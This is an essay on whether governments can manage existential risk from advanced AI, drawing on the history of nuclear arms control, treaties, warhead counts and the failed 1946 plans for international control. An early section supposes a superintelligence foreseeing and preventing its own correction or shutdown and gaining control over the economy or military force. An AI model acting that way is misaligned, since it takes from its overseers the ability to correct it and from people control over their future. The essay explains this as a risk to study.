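# Can political institutions manage existential risk from advanced AI? The evidence of nuclear weapons

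## The question and the nuclear record in outline

Whether political institutions can manage existential risk from advanced AI is a central question of AI governance, the study of how societies steer and restrain artificial intelligence. Political institutions are governments, legislatures, treaties and international bodies, along with the rules they work by. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at most tasks, and superintelligence means AI far beyond them. Nobody has yet had to govern such systems, so people who debate the question look for a precedent, most often nuclear weapons. Governments built these weapons, agreed to limit some of them, and have not used one in war since 1945. Some writers take this history as proof that governments can contain a technology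 that might destroy them, while others draw the opposite conclusion.

### Why advanced AI counts as an existential risk

Much of the concern is about misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its makers and users did not intend. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than by writing down its aims. The system can learn to score well while aiming at something other than what the measure was meant to capture. In a weak system, someone notices the fault and corrects it. A superintelligence might foresee the correction and prevent it, because a system can pursue almost any aim more easily if nobody can switch it off. If such a system also had control over the economy or military force, people might never recover the power to decide their own future, which would be an existential loss even if everyone survived.

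People can misuse an AI system that has no faults. A group might use capable AI to design a pathogen, or a government might use it to make its rule permanent.

A race between rivals makes both dangers worse. A company or state that fears coming second has a reason to cut its testing short, and a rival that sees this has the same reason. Stafford and colleagues modelled such a race in 2022. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, they found that a race is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and that spending on safety can raise the risk when it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

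Some nuclear weapons specialists now share these worries. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, called AI and nuclear war "two existential challenges". He quoted a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they could be close to automating AI research, which might carry development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". People still dispute how likely any of this is, whereas after Hiroshima no government needed persuading that the danger from nuclear weapons was real.

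### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 studies that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The studies justify the comparison on similar grounds: both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civil and military uses, and affect the balance of power between states. Many base the comparison on the size of the possible harm, which has few other precedents in history.

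They draw different lessons from the history. Several go back to the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when physicists knew that a weapon was possible and argued over what to do about it. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, concluded from Soviet spying on the wartime American bomb project that an AI laboratory cannot count on secrecy to gain time for late work on safety. Others study strategy between rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues start from deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing. They propose that each great power could deter a rival's bid for superintelligence by being able to attack the infrastructure behind it.

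A larger body of work, as Hatz describes it, concerns international institutions, mainly the idea of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites and promotes civil nuclear technology. Compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI, replaces uranium as the physical thing inspectors might count. The comparison no longer holds once training ends, because anyone who obtains the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can copy them like any other file. The last group of studies Hatz describes concerns national regulation and borrows from the rules for nuclear power stations, including the principle that a developer must show that certain risks fall below a set threshold before going ahead.

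Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons against critics who find the two technologies too different. According to Hatz, researchers use nuclear history to borrow terms for describing rivalry under extreme danger, to learn what failed, and to make bold proposals respectable by pointing out that statesmen once took equally bold ones seriously. None of these uses requires AI to be similar to nuclear weapons, and the differences are informative when researchers study what failed.

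The defence works for those purposes, but not for predicting whether governments will cope with AI. The claim that they managed nuclear weapons and will therefore probably manage AI is a forecast from one case to another, which does depend on the two being alike. Hatz's review also left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations for AI, so its sample under-represents authors who thought nothing carried over. The 43 studies are therefore good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but weak evidence of how many find it sound.

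### The main treaties and bodies

Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on the number, type, testing or use of weapons. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. Both depend on verification, which means checking by inspection, sensors or records that a party keeps an agreement. When rivals cannot agree on limits, they sometimes settle for confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as setting up a hotline or giving notice of missile launches, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting their weapons.

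| Treaty or body | Purpose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA (1957) | Inspects civil nuclear sites and promotes civil nuclear technology | Active |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Bans nuclear tests above ground, under water and in space | In force |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (1968) | Bars new nuclear-armed states; commits five existing ones to pursue disarmament | In force since 1970; 191 parties |
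| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Froze US and Soviet missile launchers; limited missile defences | Defunct; the US left the missile defence treaty in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of medium range | Ended in 2019 |
| START I (1991) | Cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear forces | Expired in 2009 |
| START II (1993) | Would have cut further and abolished land-based missiles with several warheads | Never took effect |
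| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (in force 2003) | Cut US and Russian forces, with less verification than START I | Ended in 2011 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Bans all nuclear test explosions | Not in force |
| New START (2010) | Capped US and Russian long-range forces | Expired in February 2026 |

The 1963 treaty followed protests over the health and environmental effects of nuclear testing, and it moved the explosions out of the air. But as Hall (2026) points out in *30 years later*, the nuclear-weapon states kept testing underground so that they could go on developing new weapons. This pattern, in which a limit leaves weapons development going, recurs in the nuclear record. The search for limits can also add to the arsenals, because governments have funded weapons programmes or kept them alive partly as bargaining chips, to be traded away in negotiations.

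### The tally from 1945 to 2026

In March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether any hope remained for a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he feared that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons.

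Nine states have nuclear weapons today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty. North Korea joined it, withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. South Africa built bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads they had inherited.

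Kennedy's figure of 25 described what might follow if negotiations failed, but people who compare it with today's nine nuclear-armed states often treat it as a failed forecast. Kutchesfahani (2018), for instance, writes in *THE NPT AT 50* that Kennedy predicted that another 21 countries might develop nuclear weapons within a decade, which is the top of his range less the four that already had them. Kennedy was arguing that the negotiations should continue, so he had reason to choose a high number. A partial test ban followed within months, and the NPT five years later. The gap between 25 and nine is therefore equally consistent with the treaties having worked and with the warning having always been too high.

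The world total of nuclear warheads fell by 83 per cent from its peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. These figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate that the Federation of American Scientists keeps current. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the same total for 2026, but the two estimates are not independent, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda produce both. Most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles, and the figures for Israel, India and Pakistan are especially rough.

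| State | All warheads | Usable warheads | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | Replacing Soviet-era missiles and submarines, with long delays |
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | Replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers |
| China | 620 | 620 | Growing faster than any other arsenal |
| France | 370 | 290 | President Macron ordered an increase in March 2026 |
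| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Raised its ceiling to 260 in 2021 |
| India | 190 | 190 | Expanding slightly |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Accumulating material for more |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Probably modernising |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Has material for at least 30 more |
| Total | 12,187 | 9,745 | |

The two columns of figures differ because the world total includes about 2,440 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total still falls each year as retired warheads are dismantled, but the usable stockpile is now growing. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts it roughly 130 warheads higher than a year before, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 2025 as the ninth consecutive year of increase. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert.

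Nuclear testing has nearly stopped. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to the head of the test-ban organisation in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). North Korea carried out the most recent test in 2017. Japan is the only country to have been attacked with nuclear weapons, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki 81 years ago.

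### Where nuclear arms control stands at the end of 2026

New START was the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles and at bomber bases, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) describes how verification broke down before the treaty expired. Each side could conduct 18 inspections a year, but the COVID-19 pandemic halted them in 2020, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine disrupted them again in 2022. In 2023 both governments stopped exchanging the public data that the treaty required. When the treaty expired in February 2026, outside analysts also lost their official source on American and Russian deployments.

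President Putin had offered to keep respecting the central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework. President Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China. China considers it too early to join because its arsenal is much smaller. Kimball (2026) reports in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* that no negotiations are under way with Russia or China.

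The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) described the talks as the first of their kind. Their declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kimball, a disarmament campaigner and a severe critic, considers this useful but far too little. His comparison with earlier texts is easy to check. In 2022 the same three states, with France and Britain, made the same statement about nuclear war and added a wish for progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. A formal dialogue among those five has run since 2010 without tangible results on arms control or disarmament.

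The NPT is legally more secure but politically troubled. Its parties meet every five years to review it, and the conference that closed on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, circulated four drafts. The last no longer included a call for a successor to New START, criticism of growing arsenals or a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, as United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records. The parties still could not agree on it, because of a paragraph on Iran. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), though the parties continued to express general support for the treaty. They remain bound by it and will next review it in 2031.

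The comprehensive test ban treaty is 30 years old and has 179 parties, but it is still not in force. Of the 44 states that must ratify it, eight have not done so and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. So far the habit of not testing has survived without a binding treaty, which suggests that something other than law can restrain states.

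### Four readings of the tally

Some people conclude from these numbers that institutions worked. Kutchesfahani, an arms control analyst, credits the NPT with creating an international norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, and notes that more than 50 states could have pursued them but decided not to.

Others credit power, cost and deterrence, and see the treaties as a product of these. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both found it in their interest to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1981, the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that the weapons themselves make the states that own them cautious.

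A third view is that the world was lucky. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, said in the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003) that luck had prevented nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. People who agree with him also point to other close calls, meaning accidents, false alarms or crisis decisions that could have led to nuclear use.

The remaining position is that the nuclear record, whatever explains it, has little bearing on AI. Hatz names Kaushik, Stewart, and Klyman and Piliero among the critics who stress that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads through the whole economy, is built by private companies, and is hard to detect.

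A person can hold more than one of these views, thinking, for example, that the NPT slowed the spread of weapons, that fear of retaliation kept the superpowers from war, that luck prevented disaster where these fell short, and that none of this helps with software.

The numbers alone don't show whether treaties or power politics shaped the nuclear record. The fall in warheads, for example, is consistent with both explanations. The NPT came into force in 1970, but the world total kept rising for another 16 years. Most of the fall came in the 1990s, though Kristensen and colleagues complain that officials often credit it to current or recent agreements. START I dates from that decade, but so does the collapse of the Soviet Union, which removed much of the reason for having so many warheads. Kutchesfahani attributes the reduction to the NPT "at least in part" but does not say how large that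 part is, and it can't be worked out from the warhead totals alone.

There is no record of how the same states would have handled the same dangers without the NPT, the inspectors or the test bans. The closest available estimate is Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states, which was a worried guess. Ord points out that history provides no direct counterfactuals. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failed attempts of the 1940s to put the bomb under international control, add that nuclear weapons are a sample of one.

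The count of states also suffers from a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases observed are not a fair sample. A government that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by joining a treaty against it, and it is counted among the 191 parties in the same way as a government that the treaty stopped. Kutchesfahani grants that many of the members had no desire for the weapons. Even a country that did want them can be hard to classify. South Africa gave up its bombs as it moved to end apartheid, when President de Klerk wanted sanctions lifted and his country's international standing restored. Joining the NPT was part of what this required, and the treaty gave South Africa a recognised way to prove that it had changed. The total of nine nuclear-armed states doesn't show whether South Africa would have kept its bombs if there had been no treaty to join.

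## The first attempts to control the bomb, 1939 to 1949

Case histories reveal more than warhead totals about why governments acted as they did, because the people involved left letters, minutes and memoirs. The decade from 1939 to 1949 interests writers on AI because scientists and officials tried to control the bomb before a race was fully under way. When the decade began, no government had a bomb programme, and until August 1949 only the United States had bombs.

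### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, each of these could set off another atom, and the energy would multiply into an explosion. Szilard did not yet know which element would work, but he patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

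In December 1938, chemists in Germany discovered that neutrons split uranium atoms, a process physicists named fission. Szilard, by then in New York, began asking physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it. The historian Weart reconstructed the campaign from the participants' papers in *Scientists with a secret*. Under Szilard's scheme, physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately.

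The scheme nearly worked. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a bomb unlikely and disliked secrecy on principle, but he gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. As far as the French team knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the pact, and the team did not expect everyone to keep to it. If others published first, the French might lose funding for their work on nuclear power. They had also read a news report that wrongly said an American group had announced their result first.

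In April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons, which made a chain reaction look feasible. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi's group had found that graphite could slow the neutrons in a reactor while absorbing very few of them, and a senior colleague asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that contained the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium, though he didn't realise it. That summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to let his committee vet papers on fission. American physicists were censoring their own field without government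 involvement more than a year before their country entered the war.

It is hard to say how much difference this made. Weart thinks publishing the graphite figure might have changed the course of the war. However, Soviet physicists published an accurate figure in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

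In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, Katja Grace investigated whether Szilard had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk from it. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard predicted the weapon well but that his patent achieved nothing, whether he meant it to hide the idea or to interest the military. She also concluded that his later efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German project, judging by the odds at the time, but that the project fell far behind for other reasons, so the delay may not have mattered.

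### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard also wanted the United States to start work before Germany got a bomb. In August 1939, at his prompting, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible and urging support for American research. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but Grace doubts that it caused the later acceleration. Ord's figures support this, since the American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Ord credits much of the change to the MAUD report, a British study of July 1941 that judged a uranium bomb feasible. The head of the American committee filed the report away, and nothing happened until Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied.

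Szilard therefore did less to start the Manhattan Project, the full-scale American bomb programme, than the fame of the letter suggests. But he warned about a weapon while urging his government to build it, much as some AI developers now warn about the systems they build. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and so did most of the scientists who joined him. The German programme lost priority in 1942, but the Allies did little spying on it and found out only late in the war. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing." Ord thinks the race was reasonable on the evidence of the time, because Germany had started early and had enough industry to build a bomb. But the American work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

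### Bohr and the Chicago scientists

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill, and then Roosevelt, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he called for a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but did not specify how anyone would inspect factories or dispose of weapons.

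Accounts differ on whether Bohr convinced Roosevelt. Ord writes that he did, and that Churchill then blocked the idea. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr only thought he had convinced Roosevelt, who came away suspecting that Bohr was a security risk. A memorandum that Roosevelt and Churchill signed in September 1944 supports the second account. It rejected Bohr's proposal and called for inquiries into his activities.

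Ord argues that, in hindsight, telling Stalin about the bomb would have given away little, because his spies had already told him. John Cairncross, a British civil servant, gave Soviet intelligence a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw the report. Ord leaves open whether telling Stalin would have prevented the arms race.

In June 1945 a group of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote the Franck Report. According to CERN Courier, its two main concerns were the bombing of a Japanese city and the control of fissionable material, including the problem of inspection. The scientists argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on control, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb somewhere uninhabited. A government panel that included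 Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, looked for a demonstration that would make Japan surrender and reluctantly concluded that there was none.

Szilard tried once more on 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. He and 69 colleagues petitioned Harry Truman, who had become president in April, not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender on clearly stated terms. They also asked him to weigh the danger of an arms race. Truman never saw the petition. According to Ord, it encouraged General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, to fire many of the people who had signed it. A few physicists had been able to decide what the world learned about fission in 1939, but by 1945 they were working on a project whose leaders had told them to stay out of policy.

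### The plans of 1946

Within months of Hiroshima, ideas like Bohr's became American policy. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, oversaw the drafting of an American proposal. Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote most of it.

In their report of March 1946, the consultants judged that inspection alone would fail. If states could lawfully run their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to tell honest from dishonest uses of the same equipment. The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all uranium and thorium, mine and refine them, and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. States could still operate power stations, using fuel that the Authority supplied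 in a form supposedly useless for weapons.

This changed how other states could detect cheating. A national enrichment plant would be a violation in itself, whatever its stated purpose. A state might seize the Authority's plants on its territory, but others would see it. The Authority would also distribute its plants so that no country gained too much if the system collapsed. It would do its own weapons research because, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, its staff would otherwise not know enough to recognise new threats.

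The plan relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which was meant to prevent anyone from easily making it explode by mixing in another isotope. This was a technical weakness because, as the plan acknowledged, a capable state could reverse the process, and other scientists soon criticised the reliance on it. The plan also did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs, or whether the Authority would destroy the existing ones or keep them.

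Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American case. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan and changed it. On 14 June 1946, he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later, Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
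| Ownership | Authority owns all raw material and dangerous plants | Authority runs only dangerous activities; private firms mine and refine | No international ownership |
| Early steps | Phased exchange of information and handover of plants | Survey of Soviet resources | Ban on nuclear weapons |
| American bombs | US gives them up last, with no date | US gives them up last | US destroys them within three months |
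| Violations | Illicit plants give early warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly nuclear attack | Each state punishes violators under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not central to the plan | No veto on atomic matters | Veto remains |

Baruch and the Soviet delegates argued mostly about the veto, which mattered little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, including by going to war, regardless of the voting rules.

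The order of steps mattered much more. Wallace compared the Soviet Union to a player with only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

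In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the abstentions amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

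### Why the negotiations failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure to have had more than enough causes. One was Stalin, who committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and nobody had tested Stalin's views by making him an attractive offer.

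The American monopoly also discouraged compromise. The United States was demobilising, the Red Army was much larger than any Western force in Europe, and many officials wanted the bomb to make up the difference. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, because they expected American dominance in atomic weapons to last for decades. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, while Groves usually estimated twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

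Secrecy helped Groves win that argument. He believed that the United States and its allies had gained control of the world's good uranium, and in December 1945 he put their share of output at 97 per cent. He kept the effort to control uranium secret, so few people could question what he inferred from it. Even Truman had no clear idea how many bombs the United States had. A war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 when the true number was about seven.

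Secrecy worked badly against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain sent to Los Alamos, passed on detailed designs, and other spies supplied information on plutonium and reactors. One Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 typed pages. Ord reports that historians often credit the spying with saving the Soviet programme one to two years. The secrecy rules left American officials badly informed about their own bargaining position and did not stop the Soviet Union from learning how to build the weapon.

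American domestic politics added to the difficulties. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned public opinion against sharing anything. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress and conservatives, and soon regretted it. The atomic scientists, who might have improved the plan, spent much of 1946 campaigning for civilian rather than military control of atomic energy at home.

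The hardest problem, which better politics would not have solved, was that inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have helped it choose targets. American generals and columnists were openly proposing preventive war, and military planners were struggling to find Soviet sites to bomb. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, attributes the failure to countries' resistance to giving up sovereignty. That explanation is true but incomplete, because the Soviet Union also had a military reason to keep inspectors out.

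### Sears on threats to humanity

The international relations scholar Nathan Sears developed a more general theory, macrosecuritisation failure, to explain why great powers do not deal effectively with existential risks. In his field, to "securitise" an issue is to persuade people that it threatens their survival and justifies extraordinary measures. Macrosecuritisation means doing this for a group much larger than one nation, in this case humanity. The theory grew out of his argument in *Existential security* (Sears 2020) that security policy should put human survival at its core. Global Policy's *Two meetings* recalls that he presented the theory at a conference on the last day of his life. Global Policy's *Nathan Sears* lists nuclear and biological weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial general intelligence among the threats that concerned him.

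Others have since built on Sears's work most directly in the case of the bomb. The forum post *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* introduces one such paper, published in the *European Journal of International Relations*. In that paper's account, governments built the bomb and kept it partly because people disagreed at the time about whether it threatened all humanity or required extraordinary measures.

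Zaidi and Dafoe's history describes widespread disagreement about the bomb's likely effects. The US Army expected the bomb to help slow a Soviet advance, but not to transform war. Churchill thought it could keep the Soviet Union in check, Stalin did not appear to fear it, and many of the scientists who had built it thought it threatened civilisation.

However, disagreement can't be the whole explanation. Baruch described the danger as starkly as any scientist, but he offered terms under which the United States risked very little. Leaders can sincerely say that a weapon threatens everyone and still prefer to be the ones who have it. Lewis-Jones (2025) opens *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* with Baruch's speech and offers a different explanation, that the routine of nuclear deterrence gives states a stable sense of who they are. This might help explain why governments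 keep the weapons today, but it explains less about 1946, when no such routine existed.

Another difficulty is who would act for humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but they ask in the subtitle of *Existential security* whether such a policy means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". A physicist who advised the Soviet delegation raised the same objection in 1946, when he predicted that any international authority would probably be American in practice. His objection was reasonable, since the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations at the time.

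### Whether any version could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. They think an agreement would have required a very different world. Stalin might have died in late 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or the United States and the Soviet Union might have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia. Equal military strength would have made a balanced bargain easier to find. Leaders might also have worried far more about a long arms race than they did.

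Zaidi and Dafoe also consider control by force, through an American attack on the Soviet programme. The idea had respectable supporters. According to one listener, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in a speech for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and poor information about where to drop them. An attack would probably have led to a general war in which the Red Army occupied much of Europe.

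Bohr's proposal had the best timing, since in 1944 the United States and the Soviet Union were allies and neither had a bomb. But it left out the questions that later proved hard, such as the order of steps and how to verify compliance. Stimson, the secretary of war, revived the idea in September 1945, just before he retired. His proposal, which also left out safeguards, was that the Soviet Union refrain from building the bomb in return for a share in peaceful atomic energy and a Western promise not to use the weapon.

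At the United Nations in 1946, Baruch asked for international management of the whole dangerous part of the nuclear industry, and Gromyko asked for complete nuclear disarmament. Neither side proposed a limited bargain. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that compares the episode with superintelligence, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The IAEA, a weaker body than the one Baruch wanted, grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal and was founded in 1957, but that doesn't mean Stalin would have accepted something similar in 1946. Even a modest agreement would have needed some inspectors, and he objected to having any.

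### What researchers infer for AI

Ord warns against leaving work on safety until late and relying on secrecy to gain time for it. From the spying record, he estimates that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years, and he concludes that work on safety has to proceed alongside work on capability. He sees some merit in the objection that the Soviet Union had an unusual advantage because it could recruit many communist sympathisers abroad, but he guesses that spying will remain effective and hard to stop.

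Ord draws another lesson from the quarrel between Szilard and Fermi. Both wanted to be "conservative", but Fermi took this to mean assuming that a chain reaction probably would not happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would and taking precautions. Ord has seen AI developers and safety researchers misunderstand each other in the same way.

Joliot's refusal illustrates what Ord and others call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, even if the rest judge the risk too high. Fermi avoided this by accepting a vote. Joliot had not taken part in any vote, and he had reason to doubt that others would honour the result.

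Zaidi and Dafoe are more interested in how a radical proposal becomes policy. They argue that in 1946 this took a spectacular danger, a general sense that ordinary politics had failed, and the support of hard-headed officials who cared mainly about national power. These officials withdrew their support once their preferred terms met resistance. Technical experts can shape such proposals but need political skill. Zaidi and Dafoe even suggest looking for allies among officials about to leave office, like Stimson, who can back an idealistic policy at little risk to themselves.

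Some of these conditions may not recur. The negotiators of 1946 had just lived through a world war and seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas governments may have to decide about AI without a comparable demonstration. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that additional nuclear weapons are worth less and less to a state once it can reliably retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. Both differences make agreement on AI look harder than the agreement on the bomb that the negotiators of 1946 failed to reach.

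Because the episode is a single case, Zaidi and Dafoe sensibly advise learning more from how people formed beliefs and made choices at each stage than from how it ended. Used this way, the history is good evidence that secrecy can mislead a government or that cynics can back a bold plan. It can't show which cause was decisive, because all the causes were present together and we can't observe what would have happened in 1946 without Stalin. The claim that the outcome was "overdetermined" is therefore an informed judgement, but not a testable one.

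Later US-Soviet arms talks provide a partial comparison. The first round produced agreements in 1972, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the plan's failure as instructive for the second. By then the two countries had roughly comparable arsenals, one of the conditions that Zaidi and Dafoe find missing in 1946. But Stalin was also long dead, and satellites could count missile launchers without inspectors on the ground.

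## Treaties that limited some weapons and helped build others

After the failure of 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a first limit on nuclear weapons until 1963. More agreements followed, but in the same decades both countries designed better warheads, put more of them on each missile and built new submarines and bombers to carry them. Some historians think the bargains that produced the limits also produced some of these weapons. If so, the number of treaties is a poor measure of how well governments controlled the technology, and anyone who cites the treaties as a precedent for AI also needs to account for any weapons they helped produce.

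A treaty that limits some nuclear weapons can add to arsenals in four ways. A president may promise new weapons to win votes for the treaty. Designers may turn to weapons the treaty does not count. A government may build or keep a weapon as a bargaining chip. Governments may also share civil nuclear technology as a reward for accepting controls. In each case, the treaty has added weapons only if they would not have existed without it, so a promise to build weapons that a government already planned to build does not count.

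### Three purposes of arms control

Arms control can have more than one purpose, so limiting some weapons while helping to build others need not be contradictory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes three purposes and connects each to a theory of why wars start.

People who blame wars on arms industries and military establishments want disarmament, which means fewer weapons and less influence for the institutions that make them. They often accept small agreements as steps towards larger ones.

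People who blame particular weapons want stability, so they worry most about weapons that reward whoever strikes first. A large, accurate missile in a silo can destroy enemy missiles in their silos, but an enemy missile can destroy it too, so in a crisis each side has a reason to fire before it loses its own. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a country can wait to use them. Supporters of stability also distrust missile defences, because a country might risk attacking first if it could stop the enemy's surviving missiles.

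People who blame aggressive states want the states they trust to have an advantage. They use agreements to hold a rival back where it is strong, or to gain time until their own country can do better.

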